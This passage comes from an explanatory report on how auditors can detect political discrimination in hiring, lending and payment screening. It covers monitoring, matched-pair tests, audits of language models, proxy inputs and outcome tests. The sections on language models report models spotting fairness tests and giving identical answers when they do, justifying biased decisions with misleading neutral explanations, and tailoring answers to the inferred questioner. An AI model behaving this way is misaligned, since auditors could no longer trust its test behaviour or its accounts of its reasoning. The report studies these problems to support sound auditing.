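The substitution loses information about political opinion itself. Suppose an employer has 100 Catholic applicants and rejects the 20 who openly support Sinn Féin, the largest party in favour of a united Ireland, but hires other Catholics in their place. Its monitoring return will still look fair. Monitoring also can't reveal hostility to a Protestant socialist or to a Catholic who wants Northern Ireland to stay in the UK.

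The substitute measure also covers a shrinking share of workers. The Irish News (2015) reported that the commission's 25th monitoring report put the share of workers without a recorded community at 7.8%, most of them migrants. By 2023 the share had reached 16.2%. Extending the system has also been slow. According to the Integrated Education Fund (2025), teachers came under it only in May 2024, and an Ulster University paper, with Matt Milliken as principal author, found little progress in monitoring them since.

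Few other places could copy the idea, because it needs a background that most people will state, that rarely changes and that closely follows political divisions. An American auditor who used race this way would mostly measure racial discrimination.

### Keeping the audit from creating a list

Government opponents in Venezuela lost earnings and jobs because of the Maisanta database, which began with the names on a lawful petition. An employee, a hacker or a future government could misuse a file of applicants' politics in the same way.

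Some officials object even to collecting data less sensitive than politics. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to scrap the annual reports on race and sex that it has required from larger employers since 1966. The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate. Opponents replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination. Lucas's argument is stronger for politics than for race or sex, because managers can usually see a person's race and sex, but collecting political labels could tell a company something it didn't know.

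The company can avoid acquiring that knowledge if a separate trusted party, such as a university, does the comparison:

1. The company gives each applicant a random code and sends the trusted party only the codes and the decisions.
2. It sends a labelling team the codes with names and addresses, but no decisions.
3. The labelling team sends the codes and political labels to the trusted party, without names.
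4. The trusted party joins the two files, calculates the refusal rates and gives the company only the totals.
5. Everyone deletes the individual labels by an agreed date.

No single party then has applicants' names, their politics and the decisions on their applications, unless two of the parties collude. In the EU the company would also need a legal basis for sharing the data, such as applicants' explicit consent.

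Totals can still reveal an individual's politics. If a report shows that the company refused the only B supporter in a small town, anyone who knows about the refusal learns that person's politics. Comparing two reports issued a day apart can also reveal an applicant's politics if only one application arrived between them. The trusted party should therefore not publish figures for small groups and should limit how often it reports. Northern Ireland's commission publishes the make-up of individual workforces only for employers with at least 26 staff.

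Applicants can also hide their party from the auditor, using an idea that Stanley Warner published in 1965. Each person privately rolls a ten-sided die, names their real party on a roll of one to eight, and names the other party on a nine or ten. An answer doesn't prove which party someone supports, but it has an 80% chance of being right. The die causes the wrong answers, so they are unrelated to who was refused. If the parties are equal in size, the auditor can therefore correct the measured gap by dividing it by 0.6. The method makes the estimate less precise, and it cannot correct for people who decline to answer or ignore the die.

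## Testing a system with matched applications

In a matched-pair test, an auditor sends a system two applications that differ only in a political cue and compares the decisions. Because the auditor writes the applications, there is no need to find out anyone's politics. Economists have long used this method to study racial discrimination by employers, usually by changing the name on a résumé. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, a gap too small for any individual applicant to notice.

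### Building the pairs

Suppose an auditor tests the payment company that refuses 7% of party B's supporters and 4% of party A's. The auditor writes 4,000 realistic applications from sole traders and prepares four versions of each that differ only in the answer to a question about other positions the applicant holds.

| Version | Position on the form | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A cue | Volunteer treasurer, local branch of party A | With the B cue, to see whether the company treats the parties differently |
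| B cue | Volunteer treasurer, local branch of party B | With the choir, to see whether party B in particular is at a disadvantage |
| Non-political membership | Volunteer treasurer, local choir | With the blank form, to see whether any outside position matters |
| Neutral control | None | With either party, to see whether the cue helps or harms |

The cue should be something the software would process in a real application, such as a position in a party, a donation or a news article. If a sole trader volunteers "I vote for party B" on a payment form, the company might refuse the application because the statement looks odd.

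The two political cues must match in everything except which side they indicate. The treasurer of a governing party and the organiser of a radical street movement, for example, differ in much more than that. Before the test, the auditor can ask people from both parties to rate how extreme, respectable and wealthy each cue sounds. The auditor should also check that the system recognises both cues equally well. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, added signs of ethnic background to résumés and asked four language models to identify the group. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. If the same happened with party cues, the auditor would be comparing a partisan with someone of no known politics. Using several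 cues for each party also prevents the result from depending on one organisation's reputation.

The auditor should randomise the order in which it submits the versions. If the B version always arrived second, a check for duplicate applications might refuse it more often, and the auditor could mistake this for political discrimination. Human recruiters would notice four copies of the same résumé, so researchers who test them write several equally strong résumés and randomly assign the cues among them.

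Finally, the auditor should fix the number of pairs, the main comparison and the statistical test before seeing any decisions. Someone who checks the results after every hundred pairs and stops as soon as they look significant will accuse many fair companies.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose the 4,000 pairs with the A and B cues produce these decisions:

| | B version accepted | B version refused |
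|---|---|---|
| **A version accepted** | 3,710 | 70 |
| **A version refused** | 40 | 180 |

The company refused 250 of the B versions (6.25%) and 220 of the A versions (5.5%), a gap of 0.75 points. In 3,890 pairs both versions got the same decision, so those pairs don't show which cue did worse. The evidence is in the 110 discordant pairs, where the decisions differ. If the choice of party made no difference, about half of these should go against each party, as with tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

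(70 − 40)² ÷ (70 + 40) = 900 ÷ 110 ≈ 8.2

The p-value is about 0.004, so a fair system would produce a split at least this uneven in about four audits out of 1,000. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a more cautious version of the formula that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That version gives 7.6 here and leads to the same conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 points, so the auditor can be fairly sure that the B cue does harm but can't be sure how much.

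With the same rates in only 1,000 pairs, the statistic would be about 2.0 and the p-value about 0.15. A fair system would produce a gap at least this large in roughly one audit out of seven, so the result would neither establish discrimination nor rule it out. If the true gap is 0.75 points and the decisions disagree this often, a test with 1,000 pairs has only about a 30% chance of detecting it, compared with about 80% for 4,000 pairs. An auditor should calculate these chances before the test, because a test that is too small will usually find no significant difference, whether or not the company discriminates.

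The auditor would also miss the gap if they ignored the pairing. Treating the 250 and 220 refusals as coming from two unrelated groups of 4,000 people each again gives a statistic of about 2.0. Matching makes the test more sensitive because it removes differences between applicants.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If an auditor reused 100 profiles 40 times each, the resulting 4,000 pairs would provide much less evidence than 4,000 independent pairs. Gao and colleagues used each job advertisement for four pairs, so they also calculated their margins of error by resampling whole advertisements.

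Some systems, particularly those built on language models, give different answers to the same application. The auditor can measure this variation by submitting identical applications twice, but comparing it with the differences between groups requires allowing for the number of scores compared. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind in an earlier draft. The draft divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores by the difference between two identical runs, and treated the ratio of about 2.4 as a sign of substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so nearly all of that ratio would have appeared without any bias. With the four versions in the payment example, the ratio without bias would be about 1.8.

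### How people treat party cues

Software can improve on the human decision-maker it replaces without being perfect, so it helps to know how people treat the same cues. There is little evidence on this. The economist Stijn Baert told Newswise that a worldwide review of hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020 had found only one field test of political affiliation.

In *Does Politics Influence Hiring?*, Gift and Gift (2014) report on that test, which they ran in the United States. They sent three résumés in response to each of 400 job advertisements in two counties, one strongly Republican and one strongly Democratic. One résumé mentioned work for Barack Obama's presidential campaign, another mentioned work for John McCain's, and the third listed a job at a trade organisation. The table shows how often employers responded positively.

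| Résumé | Republican county | Democratic county |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| Non-partisan | 17.1% | 9.6% |
| Democratic | 14.1% | 10.1% |

Belonging to the locally unpopular party reduced the response rate by 3.0 percentage points in the Republican county and 1.9 in the Democratic one, compared with the non-partisan résumé. The advantage of belonging to the popular party was not statistically reliable. Employers might have valued experience on Obama's winning campaign more than experience on McCain's losing one, but that cannot explain why the order reversed between the counties. The main weakness is that the study covered only two counties and its applicants were all college-educated men with white-sounding names. The researchers also used a one-tailed test, which makes it easier to call a result significant.

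A much larger experiment, reported in *Political discrimination in hiring* (Sinclair and Granberg, 2026), found a different pattern. After Sweden's 2022 election, Sinclair and Granberg sent employers 11,461 fictitious applications. Listing a political affiliation reduced the chance of a positive response by about 2 percentage points, for left-wing and right-wing parties alike. An auditor who compared only left with right would have found little difference and missed this penalty. On the right, the penalty fell mainly on applicants who listed the populist Sweden Democrats, so a test with a single right-wing party could have given a misleading answer for the others. Employers in rural areas did not penalise political applicants, and Arab men did better if they named a party.

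Online experiments reveal more about motives. In *Partisan Discrimination in Hiring*, Abel, Robbett and Stone (2024) asked 1,088 American Democrats and Republicans to set the highest wage they would pay workers for transcribing receipts. Participants earned more if they hired productive workers, but they offered supporters of the other party 7.5% less than supporters of their own, and independents 2.5% less. Democrats penalised Republicans 45% more than Republicans penalised Democrats. Both sides believed that the other party's supporters were about seven points less productive. Republican workers did slightly better than Democratic ones, though the difference could have been due to chance.

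The experiment isolates the effect of party well, because participants also saw each worker's age, sex, race and education. But party was one of the few facts they had, and a recruiter with a full résumé might give it less weight. The penalty was 17% among participants who said they had focused on politics and under 3% among the rest.

*Judging Job Applicants by Their Politics*, by Sinclair, Nilsson and Agerström, reports another experiment, in which 973 employed people rated applicants. Both Democrats and Republicans marked down applicants who disagreed with them. Disagreement had a small effect on how competent the applicants seemed, but a large effect on participants' willingness to work and socialise with them. In two studies reported in *Differences in Hireability Ratings Based on Political Orientation, Gender, and Ethnicity*, by Vesper, König and colleagues (2026), participants rated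 right-wing applicants as less hireable than left-wing ones.

When people review applications, the prejudice applicants face depends on who reads theirs. A language model that many employers use could apply the same preference at all of them, much as a shared watchlist repeats one label to everyone who uses it.

### Language models that screen applicants

*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda et al., 2023) came close to repeating the American experiment with language models. It tested how models matched résumés to job categories and summarised them for employers. The results barely changed with the applicant's race or gender but did change with political affiliation and pregnancy. They are now mostly of historical interest because the models date from 2023, and summarising a résumé differently is not the same as refusing an applicant.

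Researchers have run large matched-pair audits of recent models for race and gender, but there seem to be no published audits that test current models on job, loan or benefit applications with opposing party cues. It is therefore unclear whether the models companies use today favour applicants from one party.

Research on racial bias shows why the 2023 result can't replace tests of newer models. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications each, identical except for a name typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited white candidates to a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates, choosing only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. None of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white candidates, and most favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. If political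 bias changes as much between versions, an audit applies only to the version it tested, and a company needs a new audit when it updates its model.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that bias can also depend on details of the task. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate kept models close to neutral. The researchers then added a real company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Even with the same instruction not to discriminate, interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models also inferred race from membership of a college's alumni network.

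When Karvonen and Marks asked the models for an explanation before the decision, the models justified unequal results with neutral-sounding reasons that did not reveal the bias. An auditor who finds no mention of party in 100 explanations has therefore learned little about whether party affected the decisions. Comparing decisions across matched pairs is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the explanations being true.

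Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by editing the models' internal calculations. They measured the average difference in these calculations between, for example, Black and white applicants, and moved the calculations for every applicant to the midpoint of that difference. Someone could try the same for political party, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

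The result also depends on which of a model's outputs the auditor measures. Keita and colleagues gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates, by about 1% to 3%, while the job lists differed only slightly. An auditor testing a payment company should likewise record refusals, delays, account limits and requests for more documents.

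### How the audit itself changes the result

A language model's decisions can depend as much on how an auditor asks the question as on the applicant. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

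Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings. This was roughly twice the largest racial difference on the same measure, though the gap between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the party A applicant first could easily mistake the effect of listing order for political bias.

The models also usually recognized an obvious test. When the applications in a set were identical apart from one detail, the models ranked all of them equally, whether the detail was a racially typical name or a hobby. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. These ties are little evidence of how a model would treat real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other tests by giving the candidates different qualifications and rotating the names among them,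 so that each group had equally strong applications overall. The models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time. Party cues may be even easier to spot than names, since few people mention a political party when they apply for a loan.

A finding of no bias is only as reliable as the test's ability to detect bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) observes that researchers rarely check this ability. Vohra and Ravikiran checked it by adding artificial disparities to their data. When they added a gap of half a place in the rankings, their method recovered 0.48 of a place, but it could not reliably distinguish a gap of a tenth of a place from zero. The auditor of the payment company could similarly take a copy of the software, add a rule that refuses an extra 1% of B versions, and check that the test detects the difference.

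In the same study, changing the wording of the instructions seemed to shift opinion against Black candidates by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black candidates in that part of the study had weaker applications, and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications. Sampling errors like this are easy to make when an auditor reruns only part of a test, so each subset needs its own check that the A and B applications are equally strong.

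The two studies' results do not necessarily conflict, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, while Karvonen and Marks had found bias only after adding realistic detail. The newer models may be fairer, or the plain prompts may have failed to bring out a bias. A company can best check its own system by testing the exact model, instructions and surrounding information that it uses for real applicants.

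### Why a political questionnaire is no substitute

Many more researchers have asked language models for their political opinions than have tested how the models treat applicants with different political views. They typically give a model a questionnaire on tax, immigration or abortion and place its answers on a left-right scale. Leading models usually score left of centre, and critics often take this as evidence that the models would discriminate against conservatives.

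Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, show that a model's political bias score changes with the stated politics of the person asking. They put survey questions to six models and compared the answers with those of American voters. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans 70–77% of the time. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 points depending on the model. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%.

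One explanation is that the models treat an anonymous questioner as someone who expects liberal answers. When asked which answer the questioner wanted, they picked the Democratic option 75% of the time, even with no information about that person. Törnberg and Schimmel rightly treat such reports with caution, since a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. They accept that the models lean left under ordinary conditions, but argue that the lean depends partly on who appears to be asking.

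Later work has had similar results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a user's stated ideology affected answers more than any other biographical detail in every model it analysed, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers in English, Spanish and French and found that the language of the questions also affected the answers.

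Even a stable questionnaire score wouldn't show whether a model discriminates between applicants. A questionnaire records the model's answers about issues such as immigration, whereas a screening system has to decide whether a plumber who belongs to an anti-immigration party can open an account. A model could give left-wing answers and still treat applicants from both parties equally, just as a Democratic loan officer can, or it could refuse to discuss politics and still give one party's members lower scores. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) comes somewhat closer by measuring what models associate with each party, and found that six of them favoured Democrats over Republicans. That is a reason to test for discrimination against Republican applicants, but it doesn't show that any occurs.

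Better evidence comes from changing the party and nothing else. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos and asked four models, all now outdated, whether each was positive, negative or neutral. Attributing the same statement to the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label 17 points more likely, while attributing it to the Greens made a positive label 14 points more likely. Human coders had reacted only to those two parties, but the models also reacted to more moderate ones. Using the party to interpret a vague sentence is not necessarily unfair, but if a bank's software does this when summarising an applicant's campaign literature, the party could change the summary a human reviewer reads.

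If models adapt to the person asking, as the work on questionnaires suggests, a screening model might also adapt to the employer or bank whose instructions it receives. An auditor could test this by running the same pairs with three company descriptions, one that sounds progressive, one conservative and one neutral.

### Fake applicants and ambiguous cues

Testers can easily send matched applications to a language model, but sending them to a bank is much harder. In the US, knowingly making a false statement to influence a bank's decision on a loan can be a federal crime, and a false benefit claim can be fraud even if the tester never intends to keep the money. Most websites' terms also forbid invented identities. An outside group should get legal advice before sending any applications.

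Fake applicants may fail the identity check because they have no credit history and can't provide a passport if the company asks for one. If the software refuses every application at this stage, both applications in each pair get the same result, and the test finds no bias even if later stages are biased. Résumé tests avoid this problem because employers rarely check an applicant's identity before offering an interview. However, employers who learn that researchers use a particular job site may become suspicious of unusual résumés there.

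The company or its regulator can avoid both problems by running the pairs through a copy of the system. The auditor then has to make sure the copy has the same settings as the live system, for instance by rerunning past applications and checking that the decisions match. The copy also leaves out the staff who review flagged files. To include them, the company could mix test files into their normal work without telling them which files are real.

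A political cue such as party membership may also suggest an applicant's age, income, religion or social skills, and a decision-maker may be reacting to one of those. *Party Membership as a Signal in China's Labor Market* describes an experiment designed to address this, in which researchers sent four résumés for each job: one mentioned membership of the Communist Party, one described favourable personality traits, one contained both and one contained neither. If membership helps only when the résumé does not describe the applicant's personality, employers are probably using it as a sign of good character.

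Differences in wording can also mislead an auditor. In Keita and colleagues' study, the male and female résumés differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers varied these separately, the name, title and pronouns accounted for only about a third to three fifths of the salary gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. Similarly, if the A applicant "managed a campaign budget" and the B applicant "organised protests", an auditor could misread a preference for financial experience as political bias.

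The main limitation of a well-built pair is that it measures only the effect of stating one's party. Both versions have the same postcode, income and payment history, so the test can't detect software that disadvantages party B's supporters through any of these. In the payment company's case, the B cue raises the refusal rate by 0.75 percentage points, while the gap between real supporters of the two parties is three points. Most real applicants never mention a party, so the remaining difference could come from inputs that correlate with politics, real differences in risk, or both.

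## Finding proxies for politics and separating them from real risk

Matched applications miss part of the payment company's gap. To explain that part, an auditor has to examine ordinary inputs such as trade, postcode and payment history. The same input can both indicate an applicant's politics and predict fraud, so the auditor has to separate the two effects.

### How much ordinary data reveal

The evidence closest to the payment company's case comes from Venmo, an American payment app that makes users' transactions public by default. In *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data*, Stobaugh and Murthy (2023) surveyed users about their politics and tried to predict their party from the notes they attached to payments. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study had only 218 users from each party, and the most common note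 was a single character long, which reveals little about how someone votes. A payment company also knows which shops and charities received the money. That probably reveals more, but the study did not test it.

People's choice of online forums can be more revealing. In *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, Kitchener, Anantharama and colleagues (2022) collected data on about 91,000 Reddit users who had labelled their own politics. After removing many of the most popular political forums, they used the remaining activity to predict whether a user was economically left-wing or right-wing. They were right 82% of the time, against 56% for always guessing the more common side. When they included self-described centrists, accuracy fell to 58%, against 37% for always guessing the most common label. The users in the study came from a forum devoted to political jokes, so ordinary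 customers may be harder to classify.

The paper's abstract gives a higher accuracy, 90.63%, but that figure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random right-wing user a higher "right-wing" score than a random left-wing user. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model always ranks the pair correctly.

Both studies trained software on people whose politics the researchers already knew, a step that a language model doesn't need. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, posts on subjects other than politics and asked whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat. It scored 0.80 for Reddit users and 0.69 for users of a debating site, on a measure of accuracy where guessing scores about 0.5. Posts about religion were especially informative,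 and posts about sport and music less so. The Reddit users were popular contributors to partisan forums, which probably made the task easier, but newer models may well do better.

A model can also infer a person's politics from details about their contacts. In an example from *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), an AI system examined a phone's contacts, found a "Precinct Chair" and an organisation called "Democratic Poll Greeting", and inferred that the owner had strong ties to the Democrats, though the owner might only have had a friend with such ties.

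These studies show that software could infer customers' politics from ordinary data, but not that any bank's software does so or treats customers differently as a result.

### What makes an input a proxy

An input is a proxy for politics if it is strongly associated with applicants' politics and affects the decision. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines "proxy use" of a protected trait in this way. A combination of inputs can also be a proxy, even if each one looks harmless on its own.

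Almost anything predicts politics a little, so prediction alone is not enough to show that an input is a proxy. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing" and flag many inputs that are only weakly linked to the trait. An auditor who tests 100 irrelevant inputs at the usual 5% significance level will find about five that appear to predict party.

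A factor can strongly predict a trait and affect the decision without acting as a proxy for that trait. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that decides loans by postcode in a city with two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. If the bank lends only in the white postcodes, it uses postcode as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white postcode and one Black one, postcode still predicts race and still decides who gets a loan, but the bank's distinction between postcodes is unrelated to race.

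A bank could also disguise a proxy. In another example from Datta and colleagues, the bank favours the white postcodes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. The totals for each race then look equal, although the bank is still sorting applicants by race. An auditor who saw only the totals would miss this, so the researchers inspect the program's intermediate steps.

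Deleting the party field does not solve the problem. The payment company never had such a field, and it still refuses B supporters more often. Tschantz notes that machine learning can effectively recreate a missing trait from the other inputs. Deleting the proxy works better, but not always. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) proves that leaving out a proxy is enough if the proxy does not affect any of the remaining inputs. That condition would fail if, for example, a company deleted payments to donation sites but kept each applicant's total number of small online payments, which would still include the donations.

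### Predicting party from the inputs and the score

The auditor can start by training one model to predict applicants' political labels from everything the company's software uses, and a second to predict them from the risk score alone. If the first model has an AUC of 0.75 and the second only 0.50, the software could have inferred politics, but the score doesn't rank one party's supporters higher overall. If the score also predicts party, the auditor should find out which inputs are responsible.

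The labels must come from somewhere other than the inputs. If the auditor bought a vendor's predictions, postcode might predict them well only because the vendor had used it to make them. Survey answers or party registrations avoid this problem.

A weak result does not rule out discrimination. If the auditor predicted each applicant's party only from whether the payment company had refused them, refusal rates of 7% and 4% would give an AUC of just 0.515, barely better than chance. The AUC is so low because the company accepts nearly everyone, which also makes the gap look small under the four-fifths rule.

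A strong result doesn't prove discrimination either. If supporters of one party really did commit more fraud, an accurate fraud score would predict party without using politics. The auditor can use this test only to decide which inputs to investigate further.

### Removing or shuffling a suspect input

An auditor can test how much the existing model depends on an input by shuffling that input's values among applicants, leaving everything else unchanged, and scoring everyone again. Alternatively, the company can train a new model without the input to see whether the input is necessary. The two results may differ because the new model can rely more heavily on related inputs.

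Suppose the payment company's software uses payments to donation sites as an input, and B supporters make these payments more often. When the company retrains the model without this input, refusals of B supporters fall from 350 to 315, while refusals of A supporters stay at 200. The AUC for predicting fraud falls from 0.780 to 0.779, which means the new model would give a randomly chosen fraudster a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest applicant 779 times in 1,000 instead of 780.

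The donation input is therefore a proxy, and the company gains almost nothing from it. If the AUC had dropped to 0.70, the company would have a serious argument for keeping the input. The auditor should still compare losses at the threshold the company uses, because the AUC averages over all thresholds. It could barely change even if one of the 35 people the company would now accept committed a very costly fraud.

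*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* applies a similar idea to individual decisions. The method resets the suspect inputs to the favoured group's values, scores each applicant again and flags any decision that changes. In a test on US census records, with high income standing in for a successful job application, resetting the inputs changed 8% of decisions. An auditor who reviewed the 5% of cases whose scores moved most would have found 55% of the people rejected because of their sex, race or age. Selecting people by their membership of a disadvantaged group would have found only 6%.

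Reversing every flagged decision in the study raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to only 45%. The method treated education and working hours as legitimate inputs, though both correlate with sex. The auditor knew what to reset because the tested software used sex, race and age directly, whereas a political audit would usually have to find the proxies first.

### Comparing applicants of similar risk

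Part of the company's gap may come from the kinds of business that apply. Half of B's supporters work in trades the company classes as high-risk, compared with a fifth of A's. To see how much this matters, the auditor can calculate how many B supporters the company would have refused at the rate it refused A supporters in the same kind of trade.

| Trade | A refused | B refused | B refused at A's rates |
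|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 275 of 2,500 (11%) | 250 |
| Other | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 75 of 2,500 (3%) | 62.5 |
| All | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 350 of 5,000 (7%) | 312.5 |

The company refused 150 more B supporters than A supporters. The difference in trades accounts for 112.5 of these (312.5 − 200), leaving 37.5 (350 − 312.5), or 0.75 percentage points. The remaining gap matches the one in the matched-pair test only by coincidence, because that test measured the effect of stating a party.

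The split depends slightly on whose rates the auditor uses. At B's refusal rates, the company would have refused 230 A supporters instead of 200, so trade would account for 120 of the extra refusals and only 30 would remain. The auditor should report both versions or choose one before seeing the data.

The remaining gap could also be due to chance: its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.9 points, so by itself it is weak evidence of unequal treatment. The experiment with the donation input is more persuasive because it changed the software and kept the applicants the same. It reduced B's refusals to 315, close to the 312.5 expected at A's rates. Random variation in training can also change some decisions, so the company should retrain both versions several times before anyone relies on the difference.

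Trade is only a rough measure of risk. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, propose a more thorough comparison:

1. Use all the available data to estimate how likely each person is to turn out risky.
2. Compare decisions about people from different groups with the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how much the result would change if an important factor were missing from the data.

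The method addresses two opposite mistakes. If the auditor leaves out a real sign of risk, an honest company may appear to discriminate. Controlling for too much can hide discrimination. For instance, if the auditor compared only people with the same donation history, the results would not show the effect of donations, even though the company would still be refusing people because of them. Estimating risk first avoids this problem because donations then count only to the extent that they predict fraud.

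Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million police stops in New York. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of Black pedestrians and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. Controlling for everything officers recorded before the frisk reduced this ratio to about 1.2, but comparing people with a similar estimated chance of carrying a weapon gave a substantially larger gap. Some of what officers recorded had evidently influenced their decisions more than it should have.

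The payment company would have more trouble estimating risk, because it can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have committed fraud on its system. The auditor has to assume that refused applicants resemble accepted ones with similar records, which may be wrong if staff noticed something the data omit. The company could test this assumption by accepting a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, with low payment limits to contain losses.

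### Checking who turned out to be risky

Another approach, called an outcome test, is to check what happened after the decision. If a company holds B supporters to a stricter standard, the B supporters it accepts should turn out safer than the A supporters it accepts. If it flags B supporters for fraud on weaker evidence, a smaller share of flagged B supporters than of flagged A supporters should turn out to be fraudsters.

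The test can mislead even if the company treats everyone alike. Suppose it flags anyone with at least a 10% risk of fraud. The risky applicants among A's supporters each have a 40% risk, those among B's supporters have a 20% risk, and everyone else has a 1% risk. About 40% of the flagged A supporters will turn out to be fraudsters, compared with 20% of the flagged B supporters. The company would seem to have suspected B supporters too readily, although it applied the same threshold to both.

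The test uses the average risk of everyone flagged, but fairness depends on how the company treats borderline cases. Gaebler and Goel (2024) give a similar example with loans in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. A bank lends to anyone at least 50% likely to repay, yet 71% of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64% in the other.

Gaebler and Goel suggest combining the outcome test with a comparison of refusal rates. In the payment example, both tests would point to a stricter standard for B if the company refused B supporters more often and the B supporters it accepted committed less fraud. Gaebler and Goel prove that when the tests agree in this way, the conclusion is correct, provided that one party's share of applicants steadily rises or falls as estimated risk increases. This was approximately true for racial groups in their data on lending, law schools,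 bail and policing, but they did not examine political groups.

Without that condition, both tests can be wrong at the same time. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) constructs a case in which police search drivers from one group if their chance of guilt is at least 25%, and drivers from another if it is at least 30%. Both tests suggest that the police are harsher on the second group, when they are actually harsher on the first. This can happen if risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other. If A's supporters mostly ran long-established shops and B's included many new campaign groups with no payment history, an auditor should be wary of the combined test.

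Fraud is also rare, so chance can distort the comparison. The company accepted 4,800 A supporters and 4,650 B supporters. If 48 of the A supporters and 37 of the B supporters later committed fraud, the rates would be 1.0% and 0.8%. Both tests would suggest a stricter standard for B, but chance alone would produce a difference in fraud rates at least this large about three times in ten.

The auditor also has to choose carefully which outcome to use as a measure of risk. Complaints are a poor measure because a campaign group's opponents can organise them. Confirmed losses are a reasonable one, but they can mislead if staff investigate one party's supporters more thoroughly and so find more of their fraud.

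### Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

A company that finds a proxy in its model may argue that it needs the model anyway. It can test this by looking for a replacement that predicts fraud just as well. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that there are often many equally accurate models, some of which treat groups more equally than others. These models can differ just because training involves random choices, such as which past cases a model learns from.

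*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to find these algorithms. Critics object that the search might never end, since a slightly fairer model might always exist. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose a stopping rule in response. The company estimates in advance the cost of training another model and decides how much it values reducing the gap between groups. It stops when the expected improvement is worth less than the cost. If another model costs £500 and the company values each 0.1-point reduction in the gap at £10,000, it should stop once it expects a reduction of less than 0.005 points.

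The company cannot know the expected improvement exactly, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on it from the models already trained. In their tests on credit and housing data, about 60 models were enough in every case, and each new one after that improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. In several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten models. The expense of training more models is therefore a weak excuse for not searching at all, at least for models of this size.

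However, the guarantee covers only the training procedure the company chose. A company could retrain its model 60 times, always including the donation input, and correctly certify that a 61st attempt would hardly help, even though dropping that input would remove most of the unexplained gap. The auditor should therefore ask which inputs the company varied as well as how many models it trained. The auditor should also measure the chosen model's gap on new applicants, because the best of 60 results is usually partly due to luck.

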